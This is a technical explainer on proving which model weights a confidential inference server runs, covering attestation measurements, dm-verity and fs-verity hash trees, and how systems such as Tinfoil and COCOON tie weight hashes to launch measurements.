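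Modelwrap hard-codes the cipher, key length and sector size, so the host cannot substitute a null cipher by editing a header, which is how the LUKS2 attack works. The host can alter the unencrypted partition table, but if it pointed the guest at the wrong part of the disk, the bytes read there would fail dm-verity's check.

All of this protects the weights only if the host never gets the master key, so the owner must withhold it until an attestation report shows that the guest is running approved software. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how the model's provider checks the protected environment before releasing the decryption key, and the user checks it separately before sending data. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, changing the kernel, drivers or inference server changes the measurements, and the provider must approve the new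 values before the production keys become available again.

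## Tying the root hash to the attestation report

The attestation report contains a measurement of the software that the machine started with, but not the root hash or the weights. A client has to connect that measurement to the weights through a chain of comparisons. The client makes the first few itself. Software inside the machine makes the rest, and the client can rely on those only because the earlier comparisons have identified that software. If one comparison is missing, a host can often change the weights while all the others still pass.

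### From the signature to the kernel

First, a client such as Tinfoil's follows a chain of certificates from the processor's signing key to AMD's root certificate. Without this check, the host could forge a report with any measurement.

A genuine processor can also run a machine in an unsafe mode, so the client has to check the settings in the report. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, a guide to its encrypted inference service, says debug mode should be off and the processor's firmware should meet a minimum version. If a client ignored the debug setting, the host could start the right software and then change its memory.

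Next comes the launch measurement. As an SEV-SNP machine starts, the host hands over the guest's initial memory one page at a time, and the processor hashes each page into a running value. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* gives the calculation, where LD is the launch digest:

LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ page metadata)

Each new value depends on all the earlier pages, so the host can't add, remove or reorder a page without changing the result. The client compares the final value with one it trusts. If the client accepted any value, the host could run any software on genuine hardware.

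Those first pages hold the boot firmware but not necessarily the kernel. If the measurement covered only the firmware, a host could then boot a kernel that has no dm-verity. To prevent this, measured direct boot uses one of the pages to hold hashes of the kernel, the kernel command line and the initial filesystem (the initial RAM disk, or initrd). The firmware compares the actual files with these hashes before starting them. Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification* describes an alternative, the unified kernel image, which packs the kernel, initrd and command line into one file. A host then can't alter the command line without altering the measured file.

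Anyone with the same files can calculate the expected measurement. virtee's command-line tool *sev-snp-measure* calculates it from the firmware, kernel, initrd, kernel command line, and the number and type of virtual processors, whose initial state the measurement also covers. Tinfoil sets the number of processors in a public configuration file, and according to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, a deployment request can't override it.

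Intel TDX splits the measurement between several registers. MRTD covers the firmware, and RTMR0 to RTMR3 cover later stages. COCOON, a project that pays GPU owners to run models for other people, measures the kernel into RTMR1 and the initrd and command line into RTMR2, according to its *TDX and Guest Images*. dstack, another system for confidential machines, measures the initrd into RTMR1 with the kernel, according to an audit by zkSecurity. A client therefore needs expected values that match how the machine boots.

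A malicious host can still attack a measured kernel through the ACPI tables it supplies. These tables describe the machine's hardware and can contain small programs that the kernel runs. Privasys' *Enclave OS (Virtual)* (2026) describes an attack called BadAML, in which the host uses such a program to read or write the guest's protected memory. A host that can write to kernel memory could turn off dm-verity after the measurement. Privasys ships a patched kernel that blocks these programs from accessing protected pages, and notes that the standard kernel had no fix as of version 6.19.

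### From the command line to the weights

A trustworthy kernel still has to get the right root hash, and Tinfoil has described this step in two ways. In its blog post on Modelwrap, the root hash is on the kernel command line. In its documentation, the root hash is in the configuration file, `tinfoil-config.yml`, and the command line has the SHA-256 hash of that file. The blog post ends by pointing readers to the root hash in the configuration file, so it probably leaves out the intermediate step.

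The extra step does not weaken security, because an attacker would need two configuration files with the same SHA-256 hash to change the root hash but keep the same command line. The step also lets one short value on the command line cover everything else in the file, including the machine's image version, the containers and their settings.

The file's `models` block contains the repository, commit and `mpk` value for the Gemma model from the earlier examples. At boot, the guest hashes the configuration file on its disk and compares the result with the hash on the command line. It then opens the Gemma volume through dm-verity, using the root hash from the file, and mounts the volume read-only under `/tinfoil/mpk`, in a folder whose name includes the root hash.

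If the guest skipped the comparison of the configuration file, the host could supply a file with a cheaper model's root hash, along with a disk that holds that model. Every block would match the root hash in the false file, so dm-verity would accept them all, and the attestation report would not change.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has published boot code with this kind of gap. In version 2.73 of its snapd software, *cmd_initramfs_mounts_cvm.go* reads the root hash for a confidential machine's operating system from a file on the boot partition. According to a comment in the code, a later version will check a signature on this file and record the signer's key in the measurements. Until then, a host could replace both the file and the volume, and this code would not detect the change.

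The measurement must also cover the code that enforces the root hash. Otherwise, the host could substitute an initrd that reads the right configuration file but mounts the volume without dm-verity, and then return any weights it chose.

Some of that code may be on the operating system's disk, called the root filesystem, instead of in the initrd. The host supplies that disk too. In COCOON's machines, the initrd takes the root filesystem's own root hash from the command line and opens the disk through dm-verity before starting any programs from it. Such a machine has two verified volumes, one for the operating system and one for the weights. dstack's command line also includes the root filesystem's size, which a guest needs from a trusted source for the reasons given earlier.

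The configuration file also connects the mounted volume to the inference server. For Gemma, Tinfoil's guide to model weights shows a file that identifies the container image by its SHA-256 digest and gives the command that starts vLLM, including the path of the mounted model. Whether the program uses the model at that path depends on its code.

A few settings in the file allow values that the measurement doesn't cover. For example, if the file names an environment variable without giving its value, the operator supplies the value at deployment. Another setting, `cvm_admin`, lets a container administer the whole machine. A client can see both in the public file, so it helps to read all of it, not only the `models` block.

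### The public release and the client's comparison

The client should be able to learn which measurement to expect without trusting the server. Tinfoil requires the configuration file to be in a public GitHub repository. When someone tags a new release, an automated GitHub workflow calculates the expected measurements and signs them using Sigstore, a public signing service that issues the workflow a short-lived certificate. The signature also goes into Sigstore's public, append-only transparency log.

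Tinfoil can still release a configuration with worse weights, but the log prevents it from doing so without leaving a public record. With signatures alone, Tinfoil could sign a special release for one customer and show everyone else the normal one.

Tinfoil (2025) lists the client's steps in the documentation of its verifier, a library that runs on the client's computer:

1. Fetch the digest of the latest release from GitHub.
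2. Check the signed measurements against Sigstore and its log.
3. Get the machine's attestation report and check the hardware signature.
4. On Intel machines, also check the platform's own measurements.
5. Compare the measurements in the report with those from the release.

The client must then check that it is talking to the machine that produced the report. The machine generates a key pair for encrypted connections, keeps the private key in its protected memory and includes the public key in the attestation. The client compares that public key with the one the server uses for the connection. Without this check, the host could pass along a genuine report from one machine and connect the client to another. The check also makes an old report useless to the host once the machine that held the private key has shut down.

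These automated steps show the client that the machine matches a public release, but not that the model is Gemma. To check the model, someone has to find the root hash in the release's configuration file, then connect it to the published weights by rebuilding the volume with Modelwrap. Each release with a new root hash requires another rebuild.

Customers of Tinfoil's shared inference service verify the model machines indirectly. Their software verifies a router, which runs in its own confidential machine and forwards each request to a machine that has the requested model. The router makes the same comparison with each model machine before sending it anything. The router's program includes a fixed list of which repository belongs to which model, so changing the list changes the router's measurement. Tinfoil's ordinary servers give the router only the locations of the model machines.

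The router accepts the latest release of each repository. If Tinfoil published a release with a different root hash, the router would start accepting machines with the new weights, and its own measurement wouldn't change. A customer can check for this by requesting the router's current list, which includes each model's repository, release and expected measurement, and then reading that release's configuration file. Outside customers may not be able to verify the model machines directly because those machines restrict incoming connections.

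### Where a weight hash can go

A configuration file is one of three places where the measurements can take in a hash of the weights.

| Place | One image for many models | Loading another model later |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the boot image | No, each model needs its own image | Needs a new image and a restart |
| In a measured configuration that names separate volumes | Yes, with a configuration for each model | Possible without a restart only if the configuration already lists the model |
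| In a register that the guest extends after boot | Yes, with the same boot measurements for all | Possible without a restart, but clients need a new report |

If the weights are inside the boot image, the root hash of the operating system's volume covers them too, and no further link is needed. Tinfoil decided against this because most of the image is the same for every model. An operator with ten models would have to build and store ten images, and a security fix to the kernel would require rebuilding all of them, weights included. A variation puts only the weights' root hash in the initrd and leaves the weights on a separate disk. This keeps the image small, but each model still needs its own initrd.

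A measured configuration avoids rebuilding the image for each model. Tinfoil keeps the same image and puts the configuration file's hash on the command line, which gives each model its own launch measurement. The `models` setting is a list, so one machine can have several verified volumes. In that case, the client learns which models the machine can read but must check the container's command to see which one it loads.

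On AMD hardware, the configuration's hash can also go into a separate field of the report, HOST_DATA. The host sets this field at launch, and the processor copies it into the report. Edgeless Systems describes how Kata, a program that runs containers in virtual machines, uses the field for the hash of its policy. The launch measurement can then be the same for every configuration, which makes it easier to publish and check. Because the host chooses the value, the client must check that it matches the expected hash, and the measured software must check that it matches the actual configuration.

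The third method records the hash only when the machine loads the model. RTMR3, the register that Intel TDX leaves free for this purpose, starts as zeros. Software in the guest can't set it to a chosen value but can only extend it with a digest d:

RTMR3 (new) = SHA-384(RTMR3 (old) ‖ d)

The guest cannot undo an extension to RTMR3 without restarting the machine. COCOON extends RTMR3 with the hash of its configuration, then with a fixed marker for the end of setup. Any digest the guest adds after the marker changes the register's final value.

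A machine that loads models on demand could add each root hash to RTMR3 before opening the volume. The client would need an ordered log of the digests, which it could rehash and compare with the register. A report from before the load wouldn't show the new model, and the old model's root hash would stay in the log after the operator removed the model. The client could therefore identify every model the machine had opened since boot, but it couldn't tell from the register alone which one answered a particular request.

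SEV-SNP has no such registers, so machines that use it need a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of a security chip with registers called PCRs. On Azure, the virtual TPM runs in a layer of Microsoft's software inside the protected machine. A presentation at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, describes this virtual TPM as the new root of trust, since the guest may have no direct access to the processor's own attestation functions.

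A register only records what software puts into it. BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* describes how the server in that older project put the hash of its weights into a PCR after boot. Clients could check the recorded hash, but the documentation doesn't mention any check on later reads. Without one, the host could switch the files after the server had hashed them. Recording a dm-verity root hash and opening the volume with it would prevent this, as long as the earlier measurements cover the code that records the hash and opens the volume. BlindLlama also relied on virtual TPMs created by the cloud provider's hypervisor, so its clients had to trust the host.

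### What other systems document

dm-verity is common in confidential machines, but mostly for the operating system. Tinfoil mentions Amazon Linux's attestable machine images and Confidential Containers, an open-source project, as earlier examples. In Microsoft's article on Confidential Containers, dm-verity protects the image that holds the project's own infrastructure from the host and the storage provider. Verifying that image doesn't by itself identify weights on another disk.

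| System | Operating system | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Measured firmware, kernel and initrd; read-only disk | dm-verity, with the root hash in the measured configuration |
| COCOON | dm-verity, with the root hash on the measured command line | dm-verity, with the root hash in unmeasured settings |
| Cohere | dm-verity, with the root hash on the measured command line | No hash named |
| Privasys | dm-verity, with the root hash on the measured command line | Read-only mount, no hash named |
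| Edgeless Systems | Measured boot and an integrity-protected, read-only disk | No hash named |
| NVIDIA | Measured boot | Encryption, with keys that depend on attestation; no hash named |

COCOON is the closest to Tinfoil. According to COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, models are too large to include in the TDX measurements, so a script packs each one into an archive and computes a dm-verity root hash. The root hash is only 32 bytes, small enough to measure, but COCOON passes it to the machine as a runtime variable, which it leaves out of the measurements. The machine advertises the model's name and root hash to the proxy that distributes requests.

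The proxy can still rely on that advertisement if the measured software opens the volume with the root hash it advertises. The host could choose a different model, but the machine would then advertise that model's root hash. COCOON's documentation says the host can't alter the model undetected, but it doesn't explain how the software ensures that the advertised root hash matches the one used to open the volume, so a reader would have to check the code.

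COCOON keeps its list of accepted software images and model hashes on a public blockchain, whereas Tinfoil uses GitHub and Sigstore. COCOON's team currently manages the list. As with Tinfoil's router, clients verify the proxy, and the proxy verifies the machines that run the models. Anyone can run the packing script on a public model and compare the result with the model's published name, which contains the root hash.

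Cohere documents the chain for its operating system in more detail than most. On Azure, the AMD report covers Microsoft's layer and ties the virtual TPM's keys to the hardware. PCR9 covers the command line, which contains the root filesystem's root hash, and PCR8 covers a policy that allows only approved containers. On Intel machines, according to Cohere, RTMR3 records items such as the inference software and its configuration. These checks would cover the weights if they were inside an approved container, but the guide doesn't explain where the weights are. Cohere's stated goal in its *Security Model* is to prevent everyone involved in running the service from reading prompts and responses. Meeting that goal doesn't require the client to identify the model.

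Privasys comes close to covering the weights. Its machines start with no containers, load them on request and issue a new certificate after each change. The certificate includes each container's image digest and a hash of its configuration. In one example, a container mounts `/mnt/model-gemma4-31b` as its model folder. The configuration hash can show that the container uses a folder with that name, but none of the certificate's listed fields contains a hash of the folder's contents. Adding the volume's dm-verity root hash to the certificate would cover the weights if the measured software also enforced that hash.

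Edgeless Systems' *Hardware attestation* covers version 1.4 of Continuum, the predecessor of the company's Privatemode service. Its table of PCRs lists the bootloader, kernel, initrd and command line but not the weights, although several registers are still free. According to the table, users cannot reproduce the measurements of Azure's firmware. They can compare some of them with earlier values but have to trust Microsoft about what the firmware does.

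NVIDIA's reference architecture is mainly for model owners who want to keep their weights secret. The encrypted weights can be stored in the image or on a separate disk, or the machine can download them from a server after boot. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the weights become readable only inside the measured software and the protected GPU. Attestation thus controls access to the key, but a client sending prompts doesn't learn which weights the key unlocked. Encryption with a cipher such as AES-XTS also doesn't guarantee that the weights are intact.

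Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, also uses a transparency log. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), Apple publishes every production build to it. Outsiders can use the log to check which software Apple runs, but they can identify the model only if the published build includes the weights or a hash of them.

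## What happens when the inference server reads the weights

By the time vLLM starts, the guest has mounted the model's volume and given the kernel the attested root hash. The kernel then checks each 4,096-byte block from the host before vLLM can use it.

### One read, step by step

Suppose vLLM reads part of a Gemma weight file stored in data block 9,765,625, the block from the earlier example. The kernel first checks the page cache. If the data is there, the kernel copies it to vLLM and dm-verity does nothing. Otherwise, EROFS finds which block of the volume holds the data and sends a read request to the virtual disk.

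dm-verity handles the request before the real disk does. In Patocka's code, it rejects writes, requests that go past the last data block, and requests that don't cover whole blocks. It passes everything else on to the real disk and starts fetching the hash blocks it will need. From the bottom level of the tree it fetches an aligned group of 64 hash blocks by default, enough for about 34 megabytes of weights, so a loader that reads in order seldom has to wait for the tree.

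On current confidential machines, the disk normally puts the data in a buffer that guest and host share, and the guest's kernel copies it into private memory. dm-verity hashes the private copy. If it hashed the shared buffer instead, the host could change the data after the check.

dm-verity now needs the digest that the block should have. Tinfoil describes this step as a walk up the tree from the block to the root, as most introductions to hash trees do, but the kernel works in the other direction. It keeps recently used hash blocks in a separate cache, with a flag on each one that shows whether it has passed its check. It looks first at hash block 76,293 on level 0, which holds the digest in slot 121. If that hash block's flag is set, the kernel copies the digest and doesn't need the rest of the tree. If not, it starts from the root hash and works down:

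1. Hash the root block and compare the result with the root hash. Slot 4 then gives the digest for block 4 on level 2.
2. Hash that block and compare. Slot 84 gives the digest for block 596 on level 1.
3. Hash that block and compare. Slot 5 gives the digest for block 76,293 on level 0.
4. Hash that block and compare. Slot 121 gives the digest for the data block.
5. Hash the data block and compare.

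The kernel skips the hashing in steps 1 to 4 for any hash block whose flag is already set. Because it works downwards, it always compares each hash against a digest it has already verified.

If the data block passes, dm-verity reports the request as complete, EROFS marks the page as valid, and the kernel copies the data to vLLM. The kernel often reads ahead of the program, so one request can cover many blocks. None of them becomes available until dm-verity has finished the whole request.

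### How many hashes a read takes

With nothing in the cache, the kernel computes five hashes to read one 4,096-byte block of the Gemma volume, four for the hash tree and one for the data. It therefore hashes 20,480 bytes, plus the salts. In practice, the kernel has already verified the root block, because mounting the volume reads the EROFS header through dm-verity.

Later reads take less work if they are close to earlier ones. The table shows how much work a second read takes, assuming the kernel has verified only the hash blocks for data block 9,765,625 and still has them cached.

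| Position of the next data block | Hash blocks to verify | Total hashes |
|---|---|---|
| In the same group of 128 blocks (0.5 megabytes) | 0 | 1 |
| In the same group of 16,384 blocks (67 megabytes) | 1 | 2 |
| In the same group of 2,097,152 blocks (8.6 gigabytes) | 2 | 3 |
| Elsewhere in the volume | 3 | 4 |

An inference server mostly reads long stretches in order, so verification rarely takes more than the minimum number of hashes. Reading the whole Gemma volume in order takes 15,277,999 hashes for the data and 120,302 for the tree, or about 1.008 per data block. Nearly all the work is hashing the weights, so a different tree shape would save almost nothing.

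That count assumes that each hash block stays in the cache until the kernel has read the 128 data blocks below it. If memory runs short, the kernel can drop hash blocks. When it reads one back from the disk, the flag is unset and the kernel verifies the block again, so the host can't replace a hash block between two uses. A sequential load finishes with each bottom-level hash block quickly, so it causes little repeated reading and verification. Scattered reads over a very large volume could cause more.

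Kernel developers have since changed the code in *dm verity target* (Patocka, 2012) to hash two data blocks at the same time on processors that support it. The number of hashes stays the same, but hashing each pair takes less time.

### Memory mapping and eviction

Most open models come in the safetensors format. A safetensors file starts with a short header that gives the name, number type and position of each tensor (an array of weights), followed by the weights. Loaders usually memory-map these files instead of copying them with ordinary reads.

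Mapping a file takes almost no time, because the kernel only reserves a range of addresses for it. When the loader touches an address whose page isn't yet available, the processor raises a page fault. The kernel then pauses the loader, finds the page in the page cache or reads it from the disk, and lets the loader continue. If the page comes from the disk, dm-verity checks it during this pause, which to the loader is just a slower memory access than usual.

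If the page is already in the page cache, the kernel maps it into the loader's address space without hashing it again. This helps when a model runs on several GPUs, because vLLM usually starts one process for each GPU and the processes can share cached pages.

The kernel can discard cached weights at any time, since they are unmodified copies of what is on the disk. A guest with 300 gigabytes of memory can't keep all 554 gigabytes of Kimi K2 in its page cache. The mapping remains valid after the kernel discards a page, so the next access causes another page fault. The kernel then reads the block from the host again, and dm-verity checks it again. A loader that goes through the model once causes one check per block. Eight processes that read the same files at different times could cause up to eight checks per block, if the kernel keeps discarding pages between them.

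Caching can also hide damage on the disk. On the device-mapper mailing list, a user asked why some reads of a damaged volume succeeded even though a separate verification had reported a failure. Patocka replied that the data might be coming from the cache rather than the disk. In that case, a client still gets correct data, because the cached copy passed its check when the kernel first read it.

### When a check fails

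If a data block doesn't match its digest, the kernel reads it from the disk again, into a separate buffer that no program can modify, and hashes the new copy. It does this because a program can cause a mismatch even when the data on disk is correct, for example by reading several blocks into the same memory, so that one overwrites another before the kernel hashes it. If the second copy matches, the read succeeds and the kernel logs no corruption. A host could therefore send false data the first time and correct data the second time, and the kernel wouldn't log it, but the program would receive only the correct data.

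If the second copy is wrong too, the kernel writes the block's number to its log and returns an error for the request. It also changes the volume's status from V (valid) to C (corrupted), which an administrator can read inside the guest. The log doesn't show how much damage there is, because the kernel stops reporting bad blocks after the first 100.

A bad hash block affects more data than a bad data block. If a hash block on level 0 is bad, the kernel can't verify any of the 128 data blocks below it. A bad hash block on level 2 can make 8.6 gigabytes of the model unreadable, unless the kernel still has verified copies of the hash blocks below it.

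When verification fails, an ordinary read returns an input/output error, which the inference server can report along with the name of the file. Reading a mapped file involves no function call that could return an error, so the kernel sends the server SIGBUS, which normally kills the process. Debian's *fsverity.rst*, a copy of the kernel's fs-verity documentation, describes the same two outcomes for fs-verity. An operator may see only that vLLM stopped with a "bus error" and have to look in the kernel log for the cause.

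The failure happens when the server needs the bad block. vLLM normally loads all the weights before it accepts requests, so a bad block among them stops it from starting. Other programs can run a model directly from mapped files, or load an adapter (a small set of extra weights) only when a request needs it. These programs can start normally, answer requests for hours and then fail on a block they hadn't read before. They can also fail on a block they had already read, if the kernel has discarded it from memory and the host returns different data the next time. In both cases the client loses the service but doesn't receive answers from altered weights.

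An operator can find accidental damage earlier by running `veritysetup verify`, which checks the whole volume, or by reading every file once before starting the server. Either method takes a full pass over the disk, and neither replaces the later checks.

### Direct I/O and parallel loaders

Some loaders use direct I/O, in which the kernel skips the page cache and puts the data straight into the program's buffer. The request still goes through the virtual disk, so dm-verity still checks the data. Patocka suggested direct I/O to the user on the mailing list as a way to test the disk rather than the cache.

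With direct I/O, the kernel keeps no copy of the data, so reading the same block twice causes two checks. The program's buffer must also start at a multiple of the block size, which is 4,096 bytes here. A loader written for disks with 512-byte blocks may break this rule and get an error unrelated to corruption. For fs-verity files, the kernel uses ordinary reads even if a program asks for direct I/O.

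Parallel loaders, which read several files or several parts of a file at once, also go through dm-verity. The kernel normally creates a separate verification job for each request, so several processor cores can hash at the same time. A few large requests may spread the work less evenly than many medium-sized ones, because one job handles all the blocks in its request. Two jobs may occasionally verify the same hash block at the same time. A comment in Patocka's code describes this as harmless, since both jobs reach the same result and set the same flag.

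A program could avoid the check by opening the host's disk directly instead of the virtual disk on top of it. An ordinary inference server doesn't do this, because it opens files by their path in the mounted filesystem. A container with administrator rights over the guest could open the host's disk directly, which gives clients another reason to look for such rights in the configuration file.

### Direct transfers from storage to the GPU

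GPU makers offer a faster route that bypasses the processor's memory. According to NVIDIA's *Overview Guide*, GPUDirect Storage moves data directly between storage and GPU memory. NVIDIA explains elsewhere that the processor sets up the transfer but doesn't touch the data. dm-verity can't check such a transfer because it hashes each block on the processor, in the guest's memory.

The vendors' documentation indicates that their software keeps the check in this situation and stops using the direct route. GPUDirect Storage gets its main benefit from direct I/O, and NVIDIA's *O_DIRECT Requirements Guide* lists a need for checksums among the conditions that can prevent it. An earlier, stricter version of the guide excludes any data that the CPU has to process along the way, but allows a checksum that the GPU computes. When the requirements for direct I/O aren't met, NVIDIA's cuFile library switches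 to a compatibility mode, and NVIDIA lists unsupported filesystems among the reasons for using it. In this mode, data travels through the guest's memory, where dm-verity can check it.

AMD's equivalent library, hipFile, has a more explicit rule. According to AMD's *Limitations*, any layer between the filesystem and a local NVMe drive, except LVM (the Linux volume manager), forces hipFile into its fallback mode. AMD's examples include dm-crypt but not dm-verity, though the rule also covers dm-verity because it sits between the filesystem and the drive. EROFS would also prevent hipFile from using the fast route, which AMD supports only for raw drives and the ext4 and XFS filesystems. An operator can switch off the filesystem check with an environment variable, but AMD warns that this can corrupt data.

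On a confidential virtual machine, confidential mode probably rules out reading weights directly from disk into GPU memory, with or without dm-verity. NVIDIA's release notes for confidential computing (2025) describe a bounce buffer, a staging area through which encrypted data passes between the guest and the GPU. The notes list GPUDirect RDMA, which gives other devices direct access to GPU memory, as incompatible with confidential mode. They don't mention GPUDirect Storage, but a disk that wrote directly to GPU memory would need similar access.

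According to the same notes, programs can't use host memory registration, which fixes a program's memory in place so that the GPU can fetch data from it. A loader therefore can't map a weight file and have the GPU read the pages itself. It has to send the pages through the encrypted buffer, and dm-verity has already checked them by then. dm-verity doesn't protect the weights once they are in GPU memory.

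### Options that change the guarantee

Most of dm-verity's optional settings affect how the kernel handles a bad block or how fast it works. Two of them can let altered data through.

| Option | What the kernel does | Can altered data reach the server? |
|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | Returns an error | No |
| `ignore_corruption` | Logs the bad block and returns it anyway | Yes |
| `check_at_most_once` | Stops checking a data block once it has passed | Yes, on later reads |
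| `ignore_zero_blocks` | Returns zeros where the tree calls for zeros | No |
| `restart_on_corruption`, `panic_on_corruption` | Restarts or crashes the guest after a failed check | No |
| `restart_on_error`, `panic_on_error` | Does the same when the disk reports an error | No |
| `use_fec_from_device` | Tries to repair the bad block | No |
| `try_verify_in_tasklet` | Checks small reads sooner | No |

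`ignore_corruption` may help someone who is recovering files from a failing disk. On a server, the log isn't reliable enough to reveal tampering. The kernel logs a bad hash block but still takes digests from it, so false data that matches those digests produces no log entry of its own. After 100 entries, the kernel stops logging. The volume's status still changes to C, which shows that something is wrong but not which weights changed.

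With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel keeps one bit for each data block and sets it when the block passes verification. The bits take only 1.9 megabytes of memory for the Gemma volume. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the option is meant for systems with little memory or processing power, and it detects only changes made while the system is off. On a confidential virtual machine, the host could return the genuine weights during the first load, wait until the kernel had discarded them from the page cache, and return altered weights when vLLM restarted. The kernel would skip the check because the bits were already set. The option saves no work on the first load, when the kernel has to hash every block.

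`ignore_zero_blocks` sounds similar but is safe, because the server gets the same data that a successful check would have given it. When dm-verity opens the volume, it computes the digest of an all-zero block. If the hash tree contains that digest for a data block, the kernel fills the page with zeros and ignores what the disk returned. The host can't choose which blocks the kernel treats this way, because the digest comes from a verified hash block.

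By default, the inference server receives the error, and a badly written loader could catch it and continue with part of the model missing. The restart and panic options prevent this by restarting or crashing the guest, but one bad block then stops everything else running there too. A restart also won't help if the disk is still damaged, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, other software has to prevent an endless loop of restarts. The options for disk errors ignore failures that occur while the kernel is reading ahead, since the program may never need that data.

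Forward error correction stores extra data from which the kernel can reconstruct damaged blocks. When a data block fails its check and the second read fails too, the kernel rebuilds the block and compares the result with the expected digest before using it. The correction data doesn't have to be trustworthy, because false correction data only makes the repair fail. Error correction is useful for worn-out drives but does little against a hostile host, which can damage the correction data as well. Modelwrap's packages include no correction data, so the kernel can't repair blocks on a Modelwrap volume.

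An administrator inside the guest can list a volume's options with `dmsetup table`. A remote client can't run it, so it has to rely on the measured code that sets up the volume. The kernel can also pass a description of the volume to IMA, its system for recording what a machine has loaded. In Patocka's code, that description includes the root hash, the salt, whether `check_at_most_once` is on, and any setting that replaces the normal read error.

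## Protecting individual weight files with fs-verity

A dm-verity volume is read-only, so a server can't add a model to it. A server that downloads models while running keeps the files on a writable filesystem, where fs-verity can protect each file separately. Other software has to decide which files and digests to accept.

### Enabling fs-verity on a file

Large models usually come as several weight files, called shards. Suppose one shard is 5,000,000,000 bytes long and sits on an ext4 filesystem with the `verity` feature enabled. To protect the shard, a program opens it for reading and sends the kernel a request called FS_IOC_ENABLE_VERITY. The request specifies the hash algorithm and block size, and can include a signature and a salt of up to 32 bytes. An operator can do the same from the command line with `fsverity enable`.

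The program needs permission to write to the file, but no process may have it open for writing, because the contents must not change while the kernel hashes them. The kernel reads the whole shard, builds and saves the tree, and marks the file as protected. According to Debian's copy of the kernel documentation, a failed or interrupted request leaves the file unchanged.

Once fs-verity is enabled on a file, no program can open the file for writing or change its length, and no request turns the protection off. Users with the usual rights can still rename or delete the file and change its owner, permissions and timestamps. To update a shard, an operator writes a new file and renames it over the old one.

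On ext4 and f2fs, the kernel stores the tree beyond the end of the file, starting at the next multiple of 65,536 bytes. For this shard, the tree starts at byte 5,000,003,584 and takes up about 39 megabytes. Programs can't read past the end of the file, so they can't read the tree. btrfs stores the tree in separate internal records.

### The descriptor and the file digest

A root hash alone doesn't identify a file. The last block of the example shard holds only 512 bytes of data, and the kernel fills the other 3,584 bytes with zeros before hashing it. A file with one more zero byte at the end would have the same padded block, and therefore the same root hash.

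A 4,096-byte file containing a copy of the root block of the shard's tree (75 digests followed by zeros) would have the same root hash as the 5-gigabyte shard. This is because, if a file fits in a single block, fs-verity uses the hash of that block as the root hash.

dm-verity has a similar ambiguity, which is why the guest must get the volume's size from a trusted source. fs-verity resolves it with a 256-byte record called the descriptor, which contains the root hash, the file's size and the tree's parameters. The hash of this record is the fs-verity file digest:

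file digest = SHA-256(descriptor)

| Field | Bytes | Value for the example shard |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 1 |
| Hash algorithm | 1 | 1, meaning SHA-256 |
| Block size, as a power of two | 1 | 12, meaning 4,096 bytes |
| Salt length | 1 | 0 |
| Reserved | 4 | Zeros |
| File size | 8 | 5,000,000,000 |
| Root hash | 64 | The 32-byte root hash, then zeros |
| Salt | 32 | Zeros |
| Reserved | 144 | Zeros |

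The shard, the slightly longer file and the 4,096-byte file have the same root hash but different sizes, so their file digests differ.

Anyone with a copy of the shard can compute its file digest with `fsverity digest`, even on a filesystem that doesn't support fs-verity. They must use the same algorithm, block size and salt. This digest won't match the SHA-256 hash that Hugging Face shows, because that hash is computed directly from the file's bytes, without a Merkle tree. Someone therefore has to download the shard to compute its fs-verity digest.

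The descriptor doesn't contain the file's name or repository, so identical shards hashed with the same settings have the same digest wherever they come from. Correcting a README file changes the root hash of a Modelwrap volume but not the fs-verity digests of the shards.

### Getting the digest in constant time

When a program opens a protected file, the kernel reads the descriptor and makes the file digest available. The program can request the digest with FS_IOC_MEASURE_VERITY. The kernel returns it without reading the weights, so the request takes the same time regardless of file size.

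The digest identifies the contents that the kernel will accept, but it doesn't show that every block on the disk is intact. If a host damages one block but not the descriptor, the program still gets the expected digest. The damage causes an error only when something reads that block.

A program shouldn't rely on the file attribute that shows whether fs-verity is on. An attacker can enable fs-verity on a file with any contents, so the attribute doesn't identify the weights in the file. A program also shouldn't rely on the tree and descriptor returned by FS_IOC_READ_VERITY_METADATA. The kernel may copy these from the disk without checking them, because the request is meant for programs that do their own verification elsewhere.

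### What the digests leave out

With dm-verity, one root hash covers all the model's files and the filesystem that holds them. With fs-verity, a model in 15 shards has 15 digests, plus one for each configuration file, and none of them covers:

- the names of the files
- their owners and permissions
- which files belong to the model

These gaps allow attacks that don't change the contents of any protected file. Suppose a server stores two fine-tuned versions of a model with the same architecture. Someone who can rename files could replace the third shard of the new version with the third shard of the old one. Both files are unmodified and have fs-verity enabled, so every read would succeed, but the server would load a mixture of the two versions. An attacker could also delete a protected shard and put an ordinary file in its place, which the kernel would read without checking. If a loader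 reads every weight file in a folder, an attacker may only need to add one.

fs-verity can prevent these attacks only in combination with trusted code that knows which digest belongs to each name.

### A loader that checks each shard

Consider a model with three shards, a `config.json` and a `tokenizer.json`. The operator writes a list of the five names and their file digests, and the launch measurement covers the hash of that list, as it covers the configuration file on Tinfoil's machines. A small loader, which the measurement also covers, then does the following:

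1. Hash the list and compare the result with the measured value.
2. Open the first file on the list for reading.
3. Request its digest through the open file. Stop if the file has none.
4. Compare the algorithm and the digest with the list. Stop if either differs.
5. Keep the file open and read the weights through it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other files.

Step 5 matters because a filename can later point to a different file. If the loader checked `model-00002-of-00003.safetensors`, closed it and told vLLM to open it by name, another program in the guest could rename a different file into place before vLLM opened it. The host could also try to change the directory's records on the disk. An open file descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if someone renames or deletes that file.

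| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a block of shard 2 | The digest matches, but reading the block fails |
| Someone alters shard 2 and rebuilds its tree and descriptor | The digest differs, so the loader stops |
| An ordinary file replaces shard 2 | The file has no digest, so the loader stops |
| An older version of shard 2, with fs-verity on, replaces it | The digest differs, so the loader stops |
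| Shards 1 and 2 swap names | Both digests differ from the list, so the loader stops |
| Someone adds a sixth file | The loader never opens it |
| Someone edits the list | Its hash differs from the measured value, so the loader stops |

The loader has to check every file on the list this way. If it checked the shards but read `tokenizer.json` by name without checking it, an attacker could still change how the model interprets text.

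vLLM normally opens files by name, so this design, unlike dm-verity, requires changes to its loading code.

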